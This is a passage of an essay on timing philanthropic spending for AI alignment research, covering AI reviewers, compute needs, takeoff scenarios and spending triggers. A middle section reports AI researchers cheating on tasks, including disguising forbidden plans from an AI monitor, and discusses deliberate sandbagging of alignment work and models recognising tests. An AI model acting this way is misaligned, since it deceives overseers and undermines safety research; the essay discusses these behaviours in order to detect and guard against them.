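However, research with a good measure of success needs much less review per attempt than software does, because a researcher can discard experiments that don't work, while a company has to maintain every change it accepts. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers produced 1,601 methods, but someone who wanted to use the results would need to study only the best one or two for each failure. Reviewers' work grows with the number of results people intend to rely on, which a funder can limit.

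AI systems can also review papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no human had, the experts judged it correct 82% of the time. But different AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for human reviewers. Panels of three AI reviewers found only 46% of the specific criticisms that human panels made.

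AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI reviews on its 2026 submissions. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of survey respondents found them useful and 20% didn't. But 49% thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. It therefore seems worth paying to add one AI reviewer to a group of human reviewers, but not to replace the group with several copies of the same AI.

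### Buying labor without experiments

Even a well-directed AI researcher needs chips for its experiments, and these are a separate expense from running the researcher. If careful thought can make up for fewer experiments, labor and experimental compute are substitutes, and a funder can concentrate on buying labor. Otherwise, the two are complements, and labor without compute will soon be of little use.

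In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how strongly companies shift from people to compute when people become relatively more expensive. The two are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 is a different elasticity, between the tasks that make up research.) One version of their model gave 2.58. The other gave −0.10, which isn't possible in theory but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

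Similar data can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen much more than the price has fallen, so the company seems to be replacing people with compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.

Now suppose training the company's largest model also takes a hundred times as much compute as before, and its researchers need experiments at close to that scale. Each experiment then takes a hundred times as much compute and costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's pay. Yet the company still runs exactly as many experiments per researcher. It apparently can't replace experiments with people, so the elasticity is zero.

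The right answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will happen in large models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is correct. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on a single report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption effectively fixes the number of large experiments in the data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

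Suppose labor and compute start in balance and have equal weight, and a saver then pays for a hundred times as much labor but no more compute. The amount of research rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

The amount of compute that alignment research needs probably varies by project. Each training method in Chen and colleagues' main experiment could be run in half an hour on a single chip, so a funder could easily pay for both labor and compute. But some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for several days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them often enough to study. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Conceptual work needs little or no experimental compute. A saver who wants to be able to fund any of these kinds of work should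 budget for chips as well as model access.

If labor and compute turned out to be complements, AI labor would be less useful to the saver, but she would probably have more time to use it. The companies would face the same limit when they tried to speed up their own research. Whitfill and Wu show that, in this case, an intelligence explosion without additional chips would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

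### Systems that might hold back

So far the AI systems have been unreliable but not hostile. A misaligned system could also do alignment research badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. It might do this to keep people from learning how to detect its goals, or to make its successor share them. It could sandbag without faking any results, by recommending the second-best experiment, ignoring a promising idea or stopping a little early.

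Deliberate failure would be very hard to tell from ordinary incompetence. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment dropped their best ideas after weak tests, ignored good advice and left half of their budget unspent. A system trying to waste a funder's money might do the same. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and nothing suggests that they failed deliberately. But a funder who saw only the final papers could not have known whether the failure was deliberate.

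Asking an AI system to check its own work isn't enough. If the system sabotaged a result, a copy with the same goal might approve it. Even a copy without that goal might miss an error because it had learned the same mistaken assumptions. A company using AI to improve a product will eventually notice if the system isn't helping, but this may be harder to notice in research on whether the system itself is safe, because much of the evidence may be the system's own report.

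The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. If people can check a proof line by line, they can accept it even from a system they don't trust. If they can't evaluate the work, they have to rely on what they know about the system, such as how it behaves in other situations and what interpretability research reveals about its reasoning. Most real evaluation combines the two, and depends more on trust in the system when the work is harder to check.

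AI systems already sometimes cheat when they do research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and some of the 39 involved more than one kind. In 26, an AI resubmitted a method it hadn't changed, to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it copied the benchmark's format into its training data. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that approved its code. One AI wrote of such a plan, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Only the resubmissions ever worked, and none of the methods the paper reports came from a cheating attempt.

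This is encouraging, but the monitor and the AI researchers were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say the researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A system that was trying hard to avoid it might not write its plan down. Developers also can't count on training to remove the problem. In lectures published by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano warns that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

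### What other models and known answers can do

People can have other AI systems look for problems in a system's work, rather than trusting it completely or redoing it all themselves. Finding one fatal flaw is often easier than doing good research, and a person may be able to confirm the flaw quickly once a model has pointed it out. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught the error each time, even though it was running the same model.

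AI checkers from different developers should be safer than copies of one model because they are less likely to share a goal or a blind spot, though they may still have learned from much of the same text and been trained in similar ways. People can also use a weaker model that they have better reason to trust, but it will miss some of what a stronger one could hide. Methods such as debate are meant to break a question into parts that people can decide. In a debate, one model attacks another's argument and a person judges the outcome. Carlsmith doubts that such help can improve people's judgment without limit. For example, he finds it hard to believe that it could let an average online worker evaluate new research in string theory.

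Tests with known answers address sandbagging more directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI system a problem that people have recently solved, but whose solution isn't in its training data, and seeing whether its work is as good as expected. They also propose having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help, to learn which errors get through.

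If a system holds back on one task in ten and can't recognize the tests, there is a 96% chance that it will hold back on at least one of 30 tests. If it holds back on only one task in a hundred, people need about 300 tests for roughly the same chance. To notice, they must also be able to recognize poor work, which requires some idea of how good the system's best work is. A system that held back on everything would look less capable than it was. Where work can be scored, developers can try to draw out the system's full ability by training it on the score, but they can't do this for the judgments that are hardest to check.

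A capable system may also realize that it is being tested and do its best only then. Even a small clue could be enough, such as Bowkis and colleagues' example of an AI agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Good work on solved problems also doesn't guarantee good work on unsolved ones, especially if the system would gain something by failing at them.

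These tests therefore work best as one of several checks, and they still require people. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions because each needed experts who had worked on it for months and could spend days on the review. A set of 300 such problems would occupy a large share of the field's researchers. But today's alignment researchers produce such problems as a by-product of their work. A funder could pay them to keep some results private for a few months and use those results to test each new AI system before relying on its research.

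## What follows for different funders, researchers and timelines

Preparations such as a bank of privately solved test problems are useful only if researchers finish them before people lose control of AI. The time left depends on when AI systems take over most AI research and how long people can control them afterwards.

Forecasts published in 2026 disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably do remote computer work better than the best human experts by the early 2030s. When Dickens planned his own giving in May 2026, he assumed a median of seven years to the singularity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually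 good forecasting records. Both medians assume AGI arrives before 2100.

These forecasts are partly about different things. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is more than OpenAI needs to automate research. People also use the word AGI loosely. Cotra was once on a panel of about ten people, seven or eight of whom expected AI that could do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the group also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade, and when she questioned some of them, they backed away from the definition. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A funder should therefore give the earlier dates more weight than the institute's experts do, but can't rule out a ten-year wait.

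The length of the takeoff is just as uncertain. Researchers at Forethought have estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one. Others expect AI to raise economic growth by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### Four cases

The table shows how the two dates affect our funder with $10 million. We assume that her savings grow by 25% a year, that a fast takeoff lasts six weeks and a slow one four years, and that a new recruit needs two years of training.

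| Automation arrives | Takeoff | Savings at automation | Time left to spend them | Useful years from a new recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | Fast | $12.5 million | Six weeks | None |
| In one year | Slow | $12.5 million | Four years | 3, all with AI labor |
| In ten years | Fast | $93 million | Six weeks | 8, nearly all before automation |
| In ten years | Slow | $93 million | Four years | 12, the last 4 with AI labor |

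If automation is a year away and takeoff is fast, saving is nearly useless. The money has little time to grow, and Cotra thinks people probably wouldn't notice a takeoff of days or weeks until it was too late. Training helps only people who can be useful within months, such as experienced engineers. Nearly all the money should go to direct work, especially work that changes what the leading company does in those six weeks, since only the company could use its AI labor in time. A control method the company can adopt immediately is more useful than a research program that needs three years.

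Training is much more attractive if takeoff is slow after the same short wait. Recruits who finish a year after automation begins can still direct AI labor for three years, so short timelines alone are no reason to close a two-year training program. The funder can also keep a good part of her savings and learn what AI labor does well as she spends them. She should fund less of the routine research now, because AI systems could soon do it for much less money, but she still needs to fund direct work on how to check and control those systems.

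If a fast takeoff comes after ten years, the funder could end up with $93 million and no time to use it. She would have to spend the money before the takeoff, without knowing when it will start. Investment growth still helps, because it gives her more to spend in the later years on human researchers and on AI systems that do part of the work. People would have to solve most of the problem themselves, so she should build up the field early and increase her funding for direct research as the danger gets closer.

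Saving works best if a slow takeoff begins in ten years, and training is also a good use of money in that case. Specific research is the weakest use of money at the start, though a little of it is still worth funding. This is partly for the reasons Ord gave and partly because AI will make much of the work cheaper. The main risk for a donor who saves is that other donors will also save and then spend at the same time as she does.

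A funder can also try to slow the takeoff. If Cotra saw a clear sign that the world was about to go from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI in twelve months, she would want to stretch that transition to ten years or more. She would rather move forward slowly than pause and restart, because a restart could bring a sudden jump. Even a partial slowdown would make savings more useful, since donors would have longer to spend them.

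People disagree about how much a short delay is worth. If each doubling of the available time does the same amount of good, going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to twenty. But short delays help less if people have to solve several problems and failing at one ruins the rest. Suppose there are four independent problems, and people have a 50% chance of solving each with no delay, 75% with ten extra years and 87.5% with twenty. Their chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%. The second decade therefore helps about as much as the first, while an extra six months adds only about one percentage point. This example assumes research at today's pace, but six months with plentiful AI labor could achieve much more.

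The funder doesn't know which case she is in, so her savings may turn out to be useless. If she thinks a slow takeoff is 40% likely and the money would be wasted otherwise, saving is better than spending now only if a saved dollar would do more than 2.5 times as much good in a slow takeoff as a dollar spent now. Dickens recalculates before each donation, because the odds change even if all he has learned is that the singularity hasn't happened yet.

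### Which work to do now

One forecaster scored ten areas of AI research from 1 (hardest for AI to speed up) to 10 (easiest). The forecaster gave the most weight to how clear the feedback is and how little the work depends on computing power, followed by the need for new insight and then the length of the tasks. The five safety areas averaged 5.2 and the five capabilities areas about 6.5. The exact numbers mean little, because the forecaster spent only a week on this and averaged in ratings from chatbots.

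| Factor | Weight | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Little need for new insight | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| Overall, with two minor factors | | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Theory gets almost three-quarters of its score because it needs no computing power. Without that factor, theory would score 1.6 and the tests 5.2. AI labor for theory may therefore be very cheap once AI systems can do the work, but it could be a long time before they can.

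Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, can leave much of the engineering to later AI systems, which can write the test tasks, run them on each new model and fix what breaks. People should decide now which abilities would be dangerous and what score should make a company stop, because companies and governments need time to agree. They also need some results now, to know how close the danger is.

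In alignment theory, people should concentrate on deciding what to prove. For example, they might try to define honesty for a system that knows far more than its users. AI already does very well on difficult mathematics problems, so it may make sense to leave a proof to AI once someone has stated the problem precisely. Cotra has suggested that if AI turns out to be really good at mathematical research, funders should shift their technical grants toward more mathematical work. But theory often needs several insights in sequence, so starting now could save time that later spending can't make up.

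Funding theory now and testing later can make sense even if AI helps with both. Suppose $1 million buys four researcher-years of either theory or testing today, but in crunch time it will buy eight of theory or 200 of testing. A funder who spends $1 million on theory now and $1 million on testing later gets four researcher-years of theory and 200 of testing. If she funds testing first, she gets eight of theory and four of testing.

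Cotra applies the same rule outside research, where she favors doing now the work that AI systems will be comparatively worst at during crunch time. Her main example is physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment. AI may be able to design a better mask well before it can run a factory that makes it. Developers can train a model to write plans that people like, but training one to manage thousands of people and robots for a year is much harder.

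Building agreement also takes years. AI might help work out a treaty between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would still have to meet and accept it. They are more likely to consider a treaty that slows AI down if the idea is already familiar. The Counterfactual argues that media campaigns and lobbying could absorb billions of dollars now. It cites a 2026 Yale poll in which 24% of voters treated AI as an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living. Money can fund a campaign quickly, but the campaign may not make people care. The field's biggest film so far, *The AI Doc*, earned only $713,480 in American cinemas, about 64,000 tickets, despite excellent reviews.

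People also need control methods and tests for sabotage before they rely on research done by AI systems. They can make later work easier to hand over to those systems by writing detailed research proposals and publishing failed experiments. Some of these tools and records will help capabilities researchers too.

AI systems may have different weaknesses from the ones funders expect. Cotra points out that systems good at AI research could help improve AI's other skills, such as biodefense or moral philosophy. If they couldn't, all the work funders had left for AI would still be undone when general superintelligence arrived.

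### Foundations and small donors

A large foundation has more reason than a small donor to spread its spending over time, because it quickly uses up the best opportunities in any one year. It can also try to negotiate with AI companies for access, and it can pay to build organizations while saving money for AI labor. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that some grantmakers are spending more this year so that the jump to much larger sums will be less abrupt. This gives their staff and grantees practice with bigger budgets.

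MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, according to Forethought. This is probably because a $10,000 gift barely changes the value of the next dollar, so a small donor can give everything at once without running out of good opportunities. A reader who urged Dickens to allow for high investment returns admitted that only very wealthy people can easily get into the specialist AI funds he had in mind. Anyone can buy ordinary AI shares, but Dickens warns that after three to five years of especially good returns, shares have tended to do worse than the market.

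Small gifts can also get a project started while larger funders wait for one another. *when you donate can matter more than where* cites Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. Timaeus received its first $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 and a $455,000 grant from another fund that autumn. Manifund is describing its own success, and the second grant might have come anyway, but the first money could have let Timaeus begin work sooner. *we need unhobbled donors* argues more broadly for backing risky, early-stage projects before the new money arrives, because political opportunities close and young people choose other careers.

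A small donor who expects automation soon could borrow to give more now and less later, a possibility MacAskill raises in *When should an effective altruist donate*. This makes some sense for someone with a secure salary who believes gifts after 2028 will do little good. But she will still have to repay the loan if she is wrong about AI.

### Governments

Most government budgets run from year to year, so agencies can rarely save for crunch time as a foundation can. But governments can build stockpiles and require companies to provide information or reserve computing power. In a fast takeoff, they could use only the powers and plans they already had, while a slow takeoff would give them time to pass new laws if they understood what was happening.

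Cotra worries that red tape will make governments slower than companies to adopt AI, leaving regulators struggling to keep up with industry. An agency that can't use the latest models will have trouble checking a company whose AI produces a year's worth of research in a month. Governments should buy access and train staff now, even if they expect automation to be ten years away, because changing the rules for buying and using software can take years.

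### A researcher's choice

Someone about to enter the field has to decide whether to spend another year training. Suppose she can produce one unit of research a year if she starts now, or 1.5 units a year after a year of training. She will produce more by training first if she has more than three years in total before people lose control of AI or no longer need her help. If automation is a year away and takeoff lasts six weeks, she should start now. If takeoff lasts four years instead, she will produce six units with training and five without.

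If she thinks those two cases equally likely, the options are almost exactly equal. Training then looks better if she is learning to direct AI labor, since most of the benefit comes when that labor is plentiful. It looks worse if she is learning to run standard experiments, because AI may take over that work before she finishes. She can also avoid much of the dilemma by taking a job where she does useful research with AI agents under an experienced supervisor. A five-year doctorate depends much more on long timelines, unless she can do useful work from the start.

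### How to avoid spending too late

In his interview with Cotra, Wiblin imagined running a foundation that saw early signs of an intelligence explosion. He thought he would hesitate for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. Cotra agreed that this could easily happen. So a funder who is saving money needs to decide before she sees those signs how she will respond to them.

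Cotra suggests that foundations track their spending on AI labor for grantees separately, and check whether its share of total spending is rising as fast as AI is improving. Suppose a foundation spends 5% of its grants this way and wants to reach 60% by crunch time. If it has six years, it needs to raise the share by about half each year. If it has two, it needs to more than triple the share each year, and its grantees may not be able to use the money well. A fixed schedule could also waste money if AI remained poor at the work.

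Cotra wants foundations to test repeatedly whether AI can do their grantees' work. Every three months, a foundation could give the best available system some tasks that grantees had recently finished. Experts could then grade both sets of results without knowing which came from AI. The foundation should start buying AI labor for any task where it costs less than human work, including the cost of failed attempts and the experts' time.

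These tests matter because a foundation's own experience may be misleading. AI could be excellent at mathematics and some kinds of safety research while still making terrible mistakes in grantmaking. Cotra says the staff then wouldn't have a "visceral sense" that it was time to spend. They might keep waiting because AI hadn't changed their own jobs.

The foundation can also agree in advance on events that will trigger the release of a set amount of money. Benchmark scores make poor triggers, because models keep reaching the top of one benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one. Cotra would rather know how much faster companies are making discoveries, although that evidence comes late. She would also like to know what share of code changes are both written and reviewed mostly by AI, because this shows how much people are relying on it.

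The wording of a trigger can greatly change when a foundation spends its money. If a foundation had chosen to act when a company sold a model that could substantially help improve AI, the trigger might have gone off in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If it had waited for agents to finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help, the figures OpenAI published in September would not have met the trigger. A foundation could use both, releasing a quarter of its money at the earlier trigger and the rest at the later one. If the earlier trigger turned out to be a false alarm, a $1 billion fund would still have $750 million. The foundation should also spend a minimum amount every year, in case companies keep the most important progress secret.

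Trammell has a stricter test for donors who save over very long periods. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, he says they should wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they are rich enough to deal with crises better. He thought COVID-19 probably didn't qualify, because most of the damage would come within a few years. Losing control of AI clearly would qualify, so even a very patient donor has reason to spend on preventing it if she thinks the danger is close and her money can help.

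After a trigger is met, the foundation still has to approve the grants. Cotra described a process at Open Philanthropy in which a junior employee persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior, through two to four layers. If each layer took three weeks, four layers would take almost a quarter of a twelve-month crunch time. A foundation wouldn't want a junior employee to decide on a $1 billion purchase alone, so it needs a different process for very large grants. It could approve a list of projects beforehand, sign contracts that let it buy more AI labor at short notice, and name the people who can release the money.

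Grantmakers can work quickly when they have to. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its foundation could no longer honor its promises, Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, though she had never made one before. But she couldn't look closely at any of them. A foundation that did the slow investigation in advance would have a better chance of spending quickly and well.

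### Keeping the money for its purpose

The longer a donor saves, the more likely she is to change her mind about what the money is for. She might lose interest in AI safety, find a more fashionable cause or decide to keep the money. If the chance of this is 5% each year, she has a 95% chance of still being committed after one year but only a 60% chance after ten. A 5% annual risk would roughly cancel out an ordinary investment return of 5%. This value drift is therefore a serious risk if automation is ten years away but a minor one if it is a year away.

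A donor-advised fund, like the one Dickens uses, protects against only part of this, because the donor can still switch charities or delay giving. Irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation, the safeguard MacAskill and Davidson discuss, would protect against more of it, because the donor would also give up control over what the money is for.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that donors can invest their own money and spend it when the time is right, so saving for an emergency doesn't justify a separate foundation. This is persuasive for donors who trust their future selves and can act quickly, but less so for those who expect to be tempted to change their plans, or who would have to hire staff and find projects during a crisis. Many of the largest pledges from AI wealth are still revocable, so a binding transfer could also reassure organizations that need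 to plan around the money.

The drawback of binding the money is that a donor may later have good reasons to change her mind. She might learn that her favorite approach to alignment doesn't work, or that political work matters more than research. The foundation's constitution should therefore fix the broad purpose and leave the trustees free to choose the methods. It should also specify when they have to spend, because trustees who are paid to run a foundation have a reason to keep it going. They could be allowed to spend early if a trigger occurs, but need outside approval to delay.

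A small donor would probably waste money by setting up such a foundation herself, though she could join an existing fund with similar rules. A large donor who expects automation within a year may not have time to write a good constitution and find trustees. She should probably put that effort into giving the money away.
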